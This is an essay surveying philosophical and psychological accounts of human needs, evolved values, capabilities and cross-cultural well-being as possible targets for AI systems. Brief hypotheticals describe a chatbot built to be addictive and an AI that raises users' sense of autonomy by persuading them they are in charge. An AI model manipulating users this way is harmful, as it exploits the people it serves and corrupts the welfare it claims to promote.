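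Tribalism is harder for Dearnaley to remove, because it may be one of the widely shared values. The critic who warned of it called concern for all of humanity "a late and strange development". Dearnaley answered that the tribe should now be the species, but the critic disagreed, replying that technologically advanced tribalists were destroying each other at that moment.

History gives the critic some support. *Human Values Are Contingent* says that Christian universalism played an important part in ending most slavery, and that many early human societies were not very universalist. If people learned to care about outsiders partly through religion and argument, an AI that studied only their genetic adaptations might miss this concern, even if it found the capacity to learn it.

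### Reproductive success and welfare

Even a complete and uncontested list of adaptations would not tell designers what is good for people. Selection favours traits that leave more descendants, whether or not the people who have them are happy. Fear is a good example. Suppose that running away from a rustle in the grass costs an ancestor 1 unit of reproductive success, and staying when the rustle is a lion costs 1,000. If p is the chance of a lion, running is the better policy whenever

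1,000p > 1,

that is, whenever p is above 1 in 1,000. When the chance is only just above that, nearly 999 of every 1,000 frights are for nothing. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, since people put up with false alarms to avoid missing a fire. Someone may be miserable with anxiety while her fear works exactly as selection shaped it. An AI that served the adaptation would go on alerting her to rustles.

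People can also do well while reproducing very little. A couple who use contraception and have one child, when they could have had eight, may be delighted with their lives. If reproductive success were good for men in itself, they would be eager to donate sperm, but hardly any are. Dearnaley avoids this mistake by asking AI to serve the wants that evolution produced, rather than the reproduction they once led to. But those wants can also be bad for the people who have them. Sexual jealousy may have helped some ancestors keep their partners, but it makes many people miserable.

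This worry differs from the debunking arguments that Dale and Saad discuss, which are about whether evolved values are true. For example, an anxious woman can be certain that being eaten is bad and still be worse off because of her fear.

### The man with the sweets

Evolutionary mismatch adds to the trouble for the man whose taste for sugar is ruining his health. When sweet food was scarce, eating all one could find was a good rule, because it supplied energy and people seldom found enough to harm them. In a city full of cheap sweets, the same rule leads to diabetes and heart disease. His taste still counts as an adaptation because of its evolutionary history, but it no longer even helps him survive.

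Dearnaley considers several ways AI systems could respond in such cases. They could respect the appetite and let people eat themselves to death. They could serve the values people would have if they were perfectly evolved for modern life, or find a compromise between the two. Or they could invent better versions of Ozempic, a drug that reduces appetite, so that people's appetites suit their surroundings again.

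The preferences people would have if they had evolved perfectly for modern life are a bad guide to what AI should provide. A man who had evolved for a modern city might well dislike sweets, but he might also loathe contraception, since it keeps many people from having many more descendants. An AI that served this imaginary man would improve the real man's diet and then interfere with his contraception. A compromise between the real man's appetite and his health needs some way to weigh them, and evolutionary psychology doesn't provide it. A drug that reduces his taste for sweets may be the best answer if he asks for it, but his consent would justify it, not the way that taste evolved. If the AI made him take the drug, it would be changing him to meet its target.

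Dearnaley argues that evolutionary psychology gives no answer here because it predicts best when a species is in balance with its environment, and modern humans are not. He looks instead at what societies do. They leave people alone when little is at stake, and use warning labels, nagging and social pressure when the danger is greater. Most people accept this because they like sugar but also want to live. When he resorts to Yudkowsky's conditions, he adds the condition that people were also "more evolved", though perhaps only up to a point.

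A commenter said that this continued Yudkowsky's proposal rather than replacing it. Dearnaley partly agreed. He still thinks evolutionary psychology is a firmer starting point for research, and would use extrapolated volition mainly where evolved values have become harmful. But these are the cases where people have needed help with their evolved values, and cheap food, social media and AI companions keep creating more of them.

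An assistant can use the evolutionary explanation to choose how to help. If a man eats too many sweets because human tastes evolved when sweet food was scarce, lecturing him about willpower will probably do less than keeping sweets out of the house. On Dearnaley's account, whether the assistant should help him eat less depends on what he would want if he were better informed. He probably would want help. But if he fully understood the risks and still preferred the sweets and a shorter life, the assistant would have to let him have them, even if his body badly needed something else.

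## Needs as an account of welfare

The man with the sweets needs a better diet whether or not he wants one, and however his tastes evolved. This is a claim about what will happen to him without it. Theories of need build an account of welfare from claims like this. They mostly avoid the word "natural", since a diabetic needs manufactured insulin as much as anyone needs sleep. Psychologists also have theories of need, such as Abraham Maslow's hierarchy and self-determination theory, but philosophers have mainly asked what a need is and why anyone should meet it.

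### Needs and further ends

The political philosopher Brian Barry argued in 1965 that a statement of need is incomplete unless it includes what the person needs the thing for. If Mary needs a hat, it makes sense to ask why, and the answer might be that she burns easily. Barry concluded that only the ends matter. An arsonist needs a match, but his end is bad, so nobody has a reason to give him the match. Moore had said much the same about the word "necessary". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Barry granted that in some core cases everyone can guess the end, such as health, but he still considered the need "derivative".

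David Wiggins replied that "need" has two senses. In the instrumental sense, a person can need something for any purpose, even a harmful one such as arson. In the categorical sense, the purpose is to avoid harm, and this is part of the word's meaning. It would be strange to ask what a baby needs a clean nappy for, because anyone who knows what babies and nappies are already knows the answer.

Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, doubts that "need" has two senses. Its meaning doesn't change between "Hillary needs water" and "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" in the way that the meaning of "bank" changes between a river bank and a bank that lends money. He thinks "need", like "must", is used to state what some standard requires, and the standard varies from one sentence to another. Triangles need three sides by the standard of logic, and Hillary needs the delegates by the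 rules of the election.

Fletcher is probably right about the word "need", but this makes little difference to what AI should aim for. Barry would have designers choose an end and work out what it requires. If they chose to prevent serious harm, they would arrive at roughly what Wiggins calls categorical needs. On either account, they would still have to say what counts as harm.

### Defining a need

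Wiggins defined needs in terms of possible futures. Roughly:

S needs x if and only if S has x in every realistic future in which S escapes harm.

There also has to be at least one such future. A realistic future obeys the laws of nature, is economically and technically possible, and does not require anyone to do something unacceptable. People need money for shoes partly because stealing them is unacceptable. Wiggins thought that the most morally important needs, which he called vital needs, are those where going without causes grave harm, the need is hard to change, and hardly anything else would do instead.

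Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, agrees that needs have to do with avoiding harm, but shows that this definition identifies the wrong things as needs. Suppose someone is stranded in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt. Warm clothes would save her, and so would a campfire or a dune buggy. By Wiggins's definition, she doesn't need the clothes, because she could escape harm without them, and the same is true of the fire and the buggy. The definition implies that she needs only something that will either keep her warm or take her to safety.

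The definition also counts some things as needs that aren't. A patient with a painful dental appointment tomorrow will get through the day unharmed only if he skips it, so by this definition he needs to skip it. The definition leaves out precautions, too. People need to wear a seat belt in a car, but the definition doesn't count this as a need, because there are realistic futures in which they escape harm without one.

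One way to avoid the desert problem is to weaken the idea of necessity. *Needs of the mind* reads "A needs X" as meaning roughly that X is the best fit for some outcome, so a hammer can meet a need better than a spoon without being the only thing that would work. Colton instead compares the person's life with the thing and without it. On this account, somebody needs x if, without x, their life from now on

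1. would for some time be unsatisfactory, and worse than it would be with x, and
2. would be worse in total than it would be with x.

The woman in the desert now needs the clothes, because without them she would probably freeze. The patient does not need to skip the dentist, because the months of healthy teeth outweigh the bad afternoon. A luxury fails the first condition when the day would be satisfactory without it.

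To include precautions, Colton replaces these values with expected values, which weight each outcome by its probability. Suppose a day is satisfactory if it is worth at least 5. Without a seat belt, a driver has a 99% chance of a day worth 10 and a 1% chance of an accident that makes it worth −1,000. The expected value of the day is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −0.1,

which is well below 5. If the belt would keep it close to 10, and the rest of the driver's life would be no worse for wearing it, the driver needs the belt, even though the journey will almost certainly go well without it. For something needed in the future, it must now be highly probable that the comparison will come out this way when the time arrives.

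This is a better definition, but it relies on a prior account of how well a life is going. Colton deliberately leaves open whether that depends on pleasure, flourishing or something else. The choice matters for the lonely user who wants a chatbot for a friend. If a life goes well only to the extent that it is pleasant, and the chatbot keeps him cheerful, then his life would be no worse without human friends and he doesn't need any. But if friendship is itself part of a good life, he still needs friends however cheerful he is. So if welfare consists of feelings, an AI can change what people need by changing how they feel, and a theory of need doesn't show that welfare consists of anything else.

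The height of the line matters too. Colton suggests putting it where people would ordinarily say that a life is going well. Most theorists put it lower, at a minimally decent life or at the absence of serious harm, though *Basic needs in normative contexts* notes that serious harm can include going without clothing or learning, not only death. People can more easily agree on what belongs on the list if the line is low, but a system that met every need might then leave its users with rather bleak lives. A high line turns almost anything that would improve a mediocre life into a need.

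### What needs are for

In 1984, Harry Frankfurt sorted needs by how they relate to desire. Some needs depend on a desire that the person could give up. Someone who has decided to be a painter needs canvases, but Frankfurt calls such a need "his own concoction" (quoted in Fardell 2022, *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction*). Other needs come from a desire that the person cannot get rid of, such as an addiction. A third kind does not depend on desire at all, such as a sick person's need for medicine. Frankfurt thought that only the last two kinds have special moral force, because going without harms the person only in those cases.

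Counting addictions as needs is humane, but it creates the same problem for anyone designing a target as preferences did, because a company can create the need that its product meets. If the chatbot's maker trains it to be so absorbing that the lonely user cannot stop wanting it, he may then need it by Frankfurt's test.

David Braybrooke (1987) counted something as a basic need if a person without it could not perform the tasks of the social roles of parent, householder, worker and citizen. His list includes food, rest, companionship, education, recreation, sexual activity and freedom from harassment. He distinguished these needs, which last throughout life, from those that come with a particular project, such as a painter's need for canvases.

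It is easier to check whether someone can do a job or run a household than whether they have suffered harm in general. But a monk might do without most of these roles and live well. Braybrooke's test can allow for this, because it concerns what people require to have a genuine choice of taking up a role. The monk would need to be able to become a father, even if he chose not to. Braybrooke still has to explain why these four roles matter, because he chose them by considering what humans typically do, which isn't always good.

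In *Physical Health and Autonomy*, Len Doyal and Ian Gough (1991) give a more detailed account that comes closer to a usable specification. They define serious harm as a fundamental and lasting impairment of someone's ability to take part in society, and argue that people everywhere need physical health and autonomy to avoid it. By autonomy they mean the mental ability to think a decision through and make it.

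Everyone has these needs, but different things can satisfy them. People can get enough energy from rice or from bread. Protecting someone's health requires different things in the Arctic than in places where mosquitoes carry disease. Philosophers call the particular things that meet a general need its satisfiers. The distinction between needs and satisfiers explains why people with the same needs can ask for very different things. A New Yorker who says she needs the internet and a herder who says he needs camels may both need a way to earn a living.

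Doyal and Gough put a list of intermediate needs between the two basic needs and the many satisfiers. The list includes nutritious food and clean water, housing, health care, security in childhood, significant close relationships, economic security, education and safe birth control. They then propose statistics for measuring how well a society meets these needs. Soper's review of their book, *A Theory of Human Need*, identifies what they saw as the main danger. They wanted to avoid relativism, but a list general enough to fit every society might not help anyone decide on a policy.

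Theories that derive human requirements in different ways can reach opposite conclusions about birth control. Feser argues from the purpose of a bodily faculty that contraception can never be good for people. Doyal and Gough ask what people require to stay healthy and take part in society, and conclude that people need contraception.

The contented woman who lives alone is a harder case for them. She is healthy and makes her own decisions, so she seems to meet both basic needs. But a system that scored her on each intermediate need would report a deficiency because she has few close relationships. Relationships are on the list because people generally need them for health and autonomy. If she has both without close relationships, the low score is perhaps a reason to check on her, but not to try to find her friends.

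### What English speakers count as basic needs

Philosophers often defend their definitions of "need" by appealing to what people ordinarily mean by the word. The philosopher Thomas Pölzler and colleagues examined this ordinary meaning in three studies of English speakers, focusing on 13 features that theorists have attributed to basic needs.

In the first study, 149 people in Britain and the United States considered cases that each lacked one possible feature of a basic need. In one case, somebody completely lacked a thing called X but suffered no serious harm as a result. Participants rated whether it could still be right to say that this person had a basic need for X. Ratings ran from −3 to 3, with positive numbers meaning that people considered the missing feature necessary. Serious harm averaged −0.13, so participants were split, and helping the person to flourish averaged 0.31. Participants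 strongly denied that basic needs must be the same for everyone within a culture (−1.36) or across cultures (−1.54). In a follow-up with 153 people, the averages were lower, at −0.84 for serious harm and −0.11 for flourishing.

These abstract questions may have confused some participants, so the second study asked 314 people to choose between pairs of short statements. Among those who considered what basic needs must be like, 73% said that meeting them must help people survive. Only 54% said it must help them grow or live well, which is not clearly different from an even split. Most (90%) agreed that people can be mistaken about their basic needs, and 81% agreed that these needs are more than things people want. But only 17% thought that someone's needs are independent of what that person believes about them.

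In the third study, 93 people explained basic needs in their own words. They mentioned survival most often and flourishing second. Nobody mentioned anything like objectivity.

These results support theorists who distinguish needs from wants, but not those who claim that ordinary usage restricts needs to the avoidance of serious harm. They are less clear about whether needs are objective. Most participants thought that people could be mistaken about their own needs, which is hard to explain if a person's needs depend entirely on that person's beliefs. Some participants may have been thinking of satisfiers, which do vary, although most examples people gave in the first study were general, such as food or water. In any case, the studies are about how people use the word "need", and a diabetic who doesn't believe in insulin will fall ill without it, whatever most people say about needs.

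### Needs and capabilities

Since the late 1980s, development policy has largely replaced needs with capabilities, an idea that Amartya Sen introduced. A capability is a real freedom to do or be something. Sen calls being well nourished a functioning, and the option of being well nourished is the corresponding capability. Somebody who is fasting may eat as little as somebody who is starving, but only the person fasting has the option of eating.

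Not every option is important. The freedom to buy a sports car is a capability, and lacking it gives nobody much of a claim to help. Nussbaum therefore drew up a list of ten central capabilities that a life with dignity requires:

- living a life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, including safety from violence
- using the senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachments
- practical reason, or planning one's own life
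- affiliation with others, on terms of respect
- living with concern for other species
- play
- control over one's political and material surroundings

Gough (2003), in *Lists and Thresholds*, compared this approach with his and Doyal's and found that both aim to defend universal human interests as the basis of a political programme. The two lists overlap a good deal, and drawing up either one requires someone to judge what people cannot do without.

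The main difference is the role of choice. The capabilities approach fits the contented woman well. If she could have company but doesn't want it, she lacks nothing, and an assistant that aimed at capabilities would only keep that option open. But it may do too little for the man with the sweets. If he can already afford vegetables, he has the option of eating well and doesn't take it. An assistant could still ask whether his craving leaves him a real option, but the answer isn't obvious.

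Options can also be worthless. If a village gets clean water for the first time, nobody needs to keep the polluted well open so that the villagers have a choice. And people who have adapted to deprivation may ignore opportunities that would help them. Capability theorists accept both points and also count some of what people actually achieve. Need theorists can say that the right way to meet a need is usually to offer the means and let the person decide. A sensible version of either theory would treat water differently from friendship.

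### From a need to a reason

If John has a migraine, it seems to be a fact that he needs a painkiller. It also seems to follow that someone with one to spare has a reason to give it to him. Needs are an attractive target largely because they appear to connect facts to reasons in this way, and more firmly than wants do.

The need has to be categorical, because otherwise an arsonist who needs a match to start a fire would have a claim to one. It also has to be unmet. All humans need sleep, but a man who has just woken after a good night's sleep does not need a bed. An AI system would therefore have to know what a particular person lacks now, as well as what humans need in general.

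Even then, philosophers disagree about where the reason comes from. Some treat need as the most basic idea in morality, one that nobody can explain in other terms. Fletcher points out that this fits poorly with defining needs by harm. If John needs the painkiller because he will be harmed without it, then the harm explains why people should help him, so harm is the more basic idea.

The same point limits how far needs can close Hume's gap. Suppose "harm" is purely descriptive and covers pain, injury and the loss of abilities. Then it is a fact that John will suffer harm, but it is a further step to say that somebody should prevent it. If "harm" already means something that people have reason to prevent, that step is unnecessary, but calling the pain a harm is then a value judgement. Either way, the argument still relies on the bridge premise about preventing serious harm, though few people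 would reject it.

People also disagree about who has to meet a need. Soran Reader argued that someone has to do so only within a moral relationship, such as a parent's with a child. To explain why a passer-by should rescue an unconscious stranger, she had to count even a brief encounter as a relationship. A simpler view is that anyone who can easily meet a grave enough need has a duty to do so. A common view about love and moral support is that only people already connected with the person have to provide them. Kimberley Brownlee thinks instead that when nobody has a special responsibility for a socially deprived person, others have a general duty to keep that person company. If she is right, the lonely user may have a claim on other people, and giving him a chatbot could be a way of ignoring it.

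### The scholars and their library

James Griffin (1986) imagined a group of scholars who can have either exercise equipment or an extension to their library, and who care more about the library. The equipment seems to meet a need, because exercise keeps people healthy, while the library seems to meet only an informed desire, because it serves an aim specific to scholars. Griffin thought it would be odd if anyone were obliged to give them the equipment instead of the library.

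A defender of needs could say that the equipment isn't strictly necessary, since scholars can go for a walk. Colton's definition suggests a better reply. If the money would otherwise go to the library, and would do more for the scholars' lives overall there, then their lives would not be worse overall without the equipment, so they don't need it. This is the right result, but reaching it requires weighing everything that makes the scholars' lives go well, which a list of needs was supposed to make unnecessary.

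Fardell would question whether a scholar only desires the library. In his view, a categorical need has to be inescapable, but it doesn't have to be minimal or shared by everyone. People deeply committed to a vocation cannot simply decide to stop caring about it, and the commitment requires particular things of them. A scholar may therefore need the library. No amount of another good would replace it so, much as Grisez thought, a person's well-being is not a single quantity that different goods can raise interchangeably.

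This respects what matters to each person, but nobody could write one list of such needs for everyone. Fardell also accepts that other people may have no duty to meet these needs. His theory therefore suits a personal assistant, which can learn what its user is committed to, better than a system that distributes public money.

Griffin's example also raises a worry about paternalism, since somebody other than the scholars seems to be deciding what they need. Braybrooke, like Doyal and Gough, replies that the people concerned should take part in the decision. This is a good reply, but the scholars will then ask for the library. If the system provides whatever they choose after an informed discussion, it is again aiming to satisfy informed preferences.

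### Dividing scarce resources

Some needs are so expensive to meet that a system devoted to meeting needs might never do anything else. Researchers keep developing treatments that prolong life at greater cost, so even a rich country cannot meet every medical need. The usual reply is that a need gives a strong but not absolute reason to help, and that the weight of this reason depends on the resources available and the burden on others. That is sensible, but a list of needs does not include those weights.

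The problem arises even with a single need and very few people. Suppose three people need 8, 4 and 2 units of food, and only 7 units are available. Here are four ways to distribute them according to need:

| Rule | Units given | Units still lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the same proportion of what they need | 4, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Fully meet the needs of as many people as possible | 1, 4, 2 | 7, 0, 0 |
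| Reduce the largest shortfalls first | 5.5, 1.5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 2 |
| Weight each unit by the person's starting need | 7, 0, 0 | 1, 4, 2 |

The total need is 14 units and 7 are available, so equal proportions give everyone half of what they need. Reducing the largest shortfalls first means giving 4 units to the person who needs 8, who is then 4 units short, like the second person. Those two share the remaining 3 units and end up 2.5 short each. The third person, who was only 2 short to begin with, gets nothing. Under the last rule, a simple version of one that Roger Crisp has defended, a unit counts for 8 if it goes to the first person, 4 if it goes to the second and 2 if it goes to the third, so the first person gets all 7 units.

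A system told to minimise the total amount of unmet need could not choose between these results, because each leaves 7 units lacking. Which one is best depends partly on what is being distributed. If the units were doses of a medicine that works only as a full course, meeting as many needs as possible would cure two people and the other rules would cure nobody. If the units were food, meeting as many needs as possible might leave the first person to starve.

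People also differ in how much they benefit from the same resources. Equalising shortfalls could mean spending everything on very ill patients whom treatment barely helps, while minimising total need could mean abandoning them. Under Crisp's weighting, relieving enough minor headaches could outweigh a kidney transplant. He therefore makes trivial needs wait until the system has dealt with the serious ones, and admits that where to draw this line is "the key question". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no interpretation of distribution according to need is uniquely defensible when resources are scarce. Designers who agreed on a full list of needs would still have to choose a rule for distributing resources, and their choice would depend on what they thought was fair.

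### Paying for other people's needs

Dohmen, Meyer and Walkowitz (2026), in *Basic Needs Satisfaction as a Fundamental Distributive Principle*, investigated whether people care about meeting needs as such and will give up money to do it. They ran five experiments with 446 participants in Germany and Georgia. Each participant chose between three ways of dividing income among five people, one of whom was the participant. Beforehand, everyone read how much money a person requires each month to meet basic needs. In the German version this was 630, and one of the choices looked like this:

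| Option | Richest | Participant | Third | Fourth | Poorest | Total shortfall below 630 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,910 | 1,620 | 1,240 | 430 | 280 | 550 |
| B | 2,510 | 1,720 | 1,640 | 530 | 180 | 550 |
| C | 2,910 | 1,620 | 1,040 | 730 | 180 | 450 |

Option A is best for the poorest person, and B pays the participant most. Option C has the smallest total shortfall, and Dohmen and colleagues define concern for basic needs as minimizing that shortfall. Choosing C over B cost the participant 100 units, or about 67 euro cents in the German experiment with real payments. Across the five experiments, 19.4% of people chose C and 38.6% chose A. In another choice that set needs against the participant's own income, 27.8% chose the option that best met needs and 30.6% chose the selfish one.

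It is less clear how many people were motivated by needs. The paper gives two different figures, 34% and 48.6%, for the share who chose the needs option at least once in five choices. Neither is strong evidence, because someone choosing at random would have about an 87% chance of doing so (1 − (2/3)⁵). Choosing it at least four times is stronger evidence, and about 8.6% of participants did this, compared with 4.5% expected by chance.

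The most realistic experiment gave the weakest result on this measure. In Tbilisi, 113 people made choices that could top up the monthly incomes of real people, some of whom lived below the official subsistence level. Only 2.7% chose the needs option at least four times out of five. However, a statistical model of these five choices and 11 others found that participants gave needs some positive weight on average. So some people do seem to care about needs in particular, but probably fewer than the headline figures suggest.

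Dohmen and colleagues also examined whether participants wanted to reduce the total shortfall or the number of people below the line. Only one person is below the line in option C, so the first choice cannot distinguish these aims. In five further choices, every option left the same number of people below the line, and the needs option became more popular each time. Participants were therefore willing to reduce a shortfall even when this lifted nobody over the line. But in the first choice, about twice as many had preferred to help the poorest person as had chosen the needs option, so a designer who asked the public how to divide scarce resources would not find agreement on one rule.

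## Whether needs are the same across cultures

An AI system used in every country would require a list of human needs that holds in every country. People who call human needs universal may be claiming that all peoples have the same needs, that all peoples rank them alike, or that the same things satisfy them everywhere. The first two claims are harder to judge, but the third is plainly false, since milk feeds most adults in northern Europe but upsets many adults' stomachs elsewhere.

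To show that all peoples share a need, researchers have to show that going without it harms people everywhere, including those who don't want it. A society whose members did well without it would be a counterexample. To compare how cultures rank needs, researchers require evidence about trade-offs, such as which needs people sacrifice to meet others. To compare satisfiers, the foods, customs and other things that meet a need, they have to identify the need first and then check whether the same satisfier meets it in different places.

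People in every culture need vitamin C, and anyone who gets almost none for a few months develops scurvy. Europeans have mostly got it from fruit and vegetables, and Inuit from foods such as raw whale skin. A chemist can find the same molecule in both, so there is no doubt that these foods meet the same need. It is harder to tell whether the need for respect or freedom is the same across cultures, because psychologists have no molecule to look for and mostly have to ask people how they feel.

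### Maslow and self-determination theory

The American psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed his hierarchy of needs in *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943). It starts with bodily needs such as food, followed by safety, love and belonging, esteem, and finally self-actualization, which means becoming what one is capable of becoming. Maslow thought that each need comes to dominate people's behaviour once they have mostly satisfied the ones before it, though he allowed exceptions, such as martyrs. He claimed that the needs and their order are roughly universal, but he expected the ways of satisfying them to vary. For example, people might win esteem by hunting well in one society and by healing the sick in another.

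Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, has only three basic psychological needs and doesn't rank them. Autonomy is the experience of acting willingly, competence is a sense of mastery, and relatedness is a sense of belonging and of being cared about. According to the theory, everyone is better off when these needs are met, even in a culture that puts little value on one of them. *The Impact of Democracy on People's Well-Being through Enhanced Autonomy* (Waterschoot and Ryan, 2026) describes the theory's position as "universality-without-uniformity", because what supports a need may differ from place to place.

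### Surveys of needs and well-being

The best-known test of ideas like Maslow's is *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), by Louis Tay and Ed Diener. They used Gallup polls of 60,865 people in 123 countries. The questions covered six needs: food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. For example, people said whether they had gone hungry in the past year and whether others had treated them with respect the day before. They also rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10 and reported recent good and bad feelings.

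People whose needs were met reported greater well-being in every region of the world. Food and shelter were most strongly linked to how people rated their lives, and social support and respect to good feelings. Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that Maslow's theory was "largely correct", except that people could report good relationships and self-actualization even when they lacked food or safety. The benefit of meeting one need also depended very little on whether the others were met. An AI system that followed Maslow strictly might not help a hungry man with his loneliness until he had eaten properly for a while, but these results don't justify that delay.

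Psychologists ran a more direct test of self-determination theory with 1,051 young adults in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Each of the three needs separately predicted well-being, about equally in all four countries. The link was no weaker among participants who said they cared less about having a need met. This fits the theory's claim that these are needs rather than wants, since a need should matter to well-being however much a person wants it met. But the participants were about 20 on average and not representative of their countries' populations.

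The dispute has mostly been about autonomy, because critics suspect that it is a Western ideal. Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda (2018), in *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being*, combined earlier studies from the United States and East Asia and found an average correlation of about 0.46 between autonomy and well-being, with no clear difference between the two regions. Autonomy is therefore associated with about a fifth of the variation in well-being (0.46² ≈ 0.21), which is a lot for a single psychological measure.

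Frank Martela, Mohsen Joshanloo and Kuba Krys published a much larger study in 2026. According to Aalto University's *Having autonomy in your life is more important in wealthier countries*, it used data from nearly 100,000 people in 66 countries, interviewed between 2017 and 2023. People rated their happiness, their satisfaction, and how much freedom of choice and control they had over their lives. Autonomy was associated with well-being around the world, but more strongly in rich and individualistic countries. Martela concluded that those who call autonomy a universal need and those who say it matters more in some cultures are both right.

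The link between autonomy and happiness seems to have a few exceptions. Particle.news' *Global Study Finds Autonomy Tied to Happiness Worldwide* reports no significant link between the two in Nigeria or Lebanon, and none between autonomy and life satisfaction in Iraq. National wealth accounted for about a third of the differences between countries in how strongly autonomy and happiness go together. Rich countries also tend to be individualistic, so it is hard to tell whether money or culture is responsible.

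Other results cast doubt on a ranking of needs common to all cultures. *Cross-Cultural Variations in Predictors of Life Satisfaction* (Oishi, Diener and colleagues) reports that, among 54,446 people in 39 nations, satisfaction with money was more closely tied to life satisfaction in poorer nations, and satisfaction with home life in wealthier ones. In a second study, of 6,782 people, esteem needs such as freedom mattered more in individualist nations. *Achieving Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (Lun and Bond, 2015) proposes that the importance of particular needs also varies with age and gender. But the evidence on autonomy is mixed. Studies of children and adolescents show a stronger average link between autonomy and well-being in more collectivist countries, while Martela and his colleagues found the opposite among adults.

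### Whether a correlation shows a need

None of these surveys shows directly that people need autonomy. Cheerful people may feel freer because they are cheerful. People can also become happier when they get something they want but don't need, as football fans do when their team wins. Most of these surveys also compare people who have more of a good with people who have less, and include few who have none, so they provide little evidence about the effects of going without it.

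The opposite mistake is also possible, because something can be a need without any correlation. In a city where everybody has clean water, water can't explain why some residents are happier than others. More generally, if well-being rises in a straight line with freedom, the correlation between them is

r = b × (spread of freedom) ÷ (spread of well-being),

where b is how much one extra unit of freedom adds to well-being and the spreads are standard deviations. Suppose b is 0.5 in two countries, and well-being has a spread of 2 in both. If freedom has a spread of 2 in the first country and 0.5 in the second, the correlations are 0.5 and 0.125. Freedom does people exactly as much good in the second country, but a researcher who compared only the correlations would think it mattered far less there. A weak link in Iraq or Nigeria could therefore have several explanations besides an absence of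 need. People there may also have adapted to having little freedom, as Sen warned.

Comparing reported well-being between countries is difficult too. The Global Flourishing Study, the subject of Laine Perfas's *The things that money can't buy* (2026), has surveyed more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. In its first round, Indonesians reported some of the highest levels of flourishing and Japanese people the lowest. The scores alone don't show whether Indonesians have something that the Japanese lack or the Japanese are more reluctant to give themselves high marks.

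Even survey questions that translate well can measure different things in different cultures. *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism* (Dolan, 2026) describes research on 12,000 people in 100 cultures that tried to explain why decades of surveys made Americans look as collectivist as people in China or Japan. The surveys apparently did not separate warm feelings toward family and friends from binding duties to them. An American who loves his parents and phones them every week might give the same answers about closeness as a man who has to live with his parents and support them. An AI designer who saw only the scores could conclude that the same kind of family life suited both.

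Waterschoot and Ryan's research raises a different problem for AI. They used three sets of surveys, covering 28, 33 and 92 countries, to examine whether democracy improves well-being by giving people more autonomy. People who believed they lived in a democracy felt more autonomous and reported greater well-being. The third set compared the same countries over time, though with different people in each round, so it is somewhat better evidence than surveys from a single point in time. But a country's official democracy score only partly matched how democratic its people thought it was. Waterschoot and Ryan accept that citizens who identify with the aims of a less democratic government may not find it oppressive.

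If autonomy is a feeling of this kind, a government could raise it by improving its propaganda, and an AI system could raise it by persuading users that they were in charge. A target based on needs was supposed to prevent this. Waterschoot and Ryan also point out that large surveys often measure a need with only one or two questions, which makes it hard to check whether someone feels free because of their circumstances or because of what they have come to believe.

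### Unrepresentative samples

Much of what psychologists say about human nature comes from studying a small and unusual part of humanity. In *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan called this group WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They cited a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialized countries, which had 12% of the world's population. Many of the participants were university students.

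This matters more because the students were probably not typical. Henrich and colleagues collected evidence that people from WEIRD societies are often at the extreme end of human variation. One example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outward and the other inward. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers of the Kalahari hardly experienced the illusion. If people differ in something as basic as how long a line looks, they may also differ in whether they need self-expression, so the claim that everyone shares this need requires evidence.

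The large surveys of needs partly meet this criticism, since Gallup interviews farmers in Africa as well as students in Illinois. But the psychologists who choose the questions mostly work in rich countries. If they ask about only six needs, the results can't reveal a seventh, such as a need for good relations with one's dead ancestors, however many people respond.

### Bargaining in small-scale societies

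Henrich also studied fairness in fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers, with a team of anthropologists and economists. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) describes their use of the ultimatum game, in which one player receives a sum of money, often worth a day's wages or more, and offers part of it to an anonymous second player from the same society. Each keeps their share if the second player accepts, but neither gets anything if the second player refuses. A person who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero and, expecting others to do the same, would offer as little as possible.

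In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of a sum of money, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Students in industrialized countries usually offer between 40% and 50%. In the small-scale societies studied, average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga hardly ever refused a low offer. Among the Au and Gnau of New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there puts a person under an obligation to the giver.

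Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where making a living depended more on cooperation. Together, these two factors explained about two-thirds of the differences between groups. That figure is uncertain because there were only fifteen groups and the researchers themselves ranked the groups on both factors.

People everywhere may care about being treated fairly but disagree about what fairness requires. No society in the experiments behaved as though money were all that mattered, and the results don't show that the Machiguenga lack a need that the people of Lamalera have. But an AI system can't satisfy a general concern for fairness without information about what each society considers fair. If it tried to please everyone with generous gifts, it could leave a Gnau villager with an unwanted obligation to reciprocate.

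### Customs and morals found everywhere

In *Human Universals* (1991), the anthropologist Donald Brown described features found among all known peoples, and he later expanded the list to several hundred entries. It includes gossip, music, marriage, jokes and hospitality, but also rape, bias toward one's own group and male dominance of public politics.

Few people would want AI to provide everything on Brown's list of human universals, so being universal can't be enough to make something a need, and Brown didn't claim it was. He also recognised that some universals, such as cooking, may be very old inventions that spread because they were useful.

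In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked for moral values that societies share. They chose seven kinds of cooperation: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property. They then searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for passages that presented any of these as morally good or bad. In 961 of 962 cases, the behaviour counted as good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire a man who stole openly, because it showed that he wasn't afraid of anyone.

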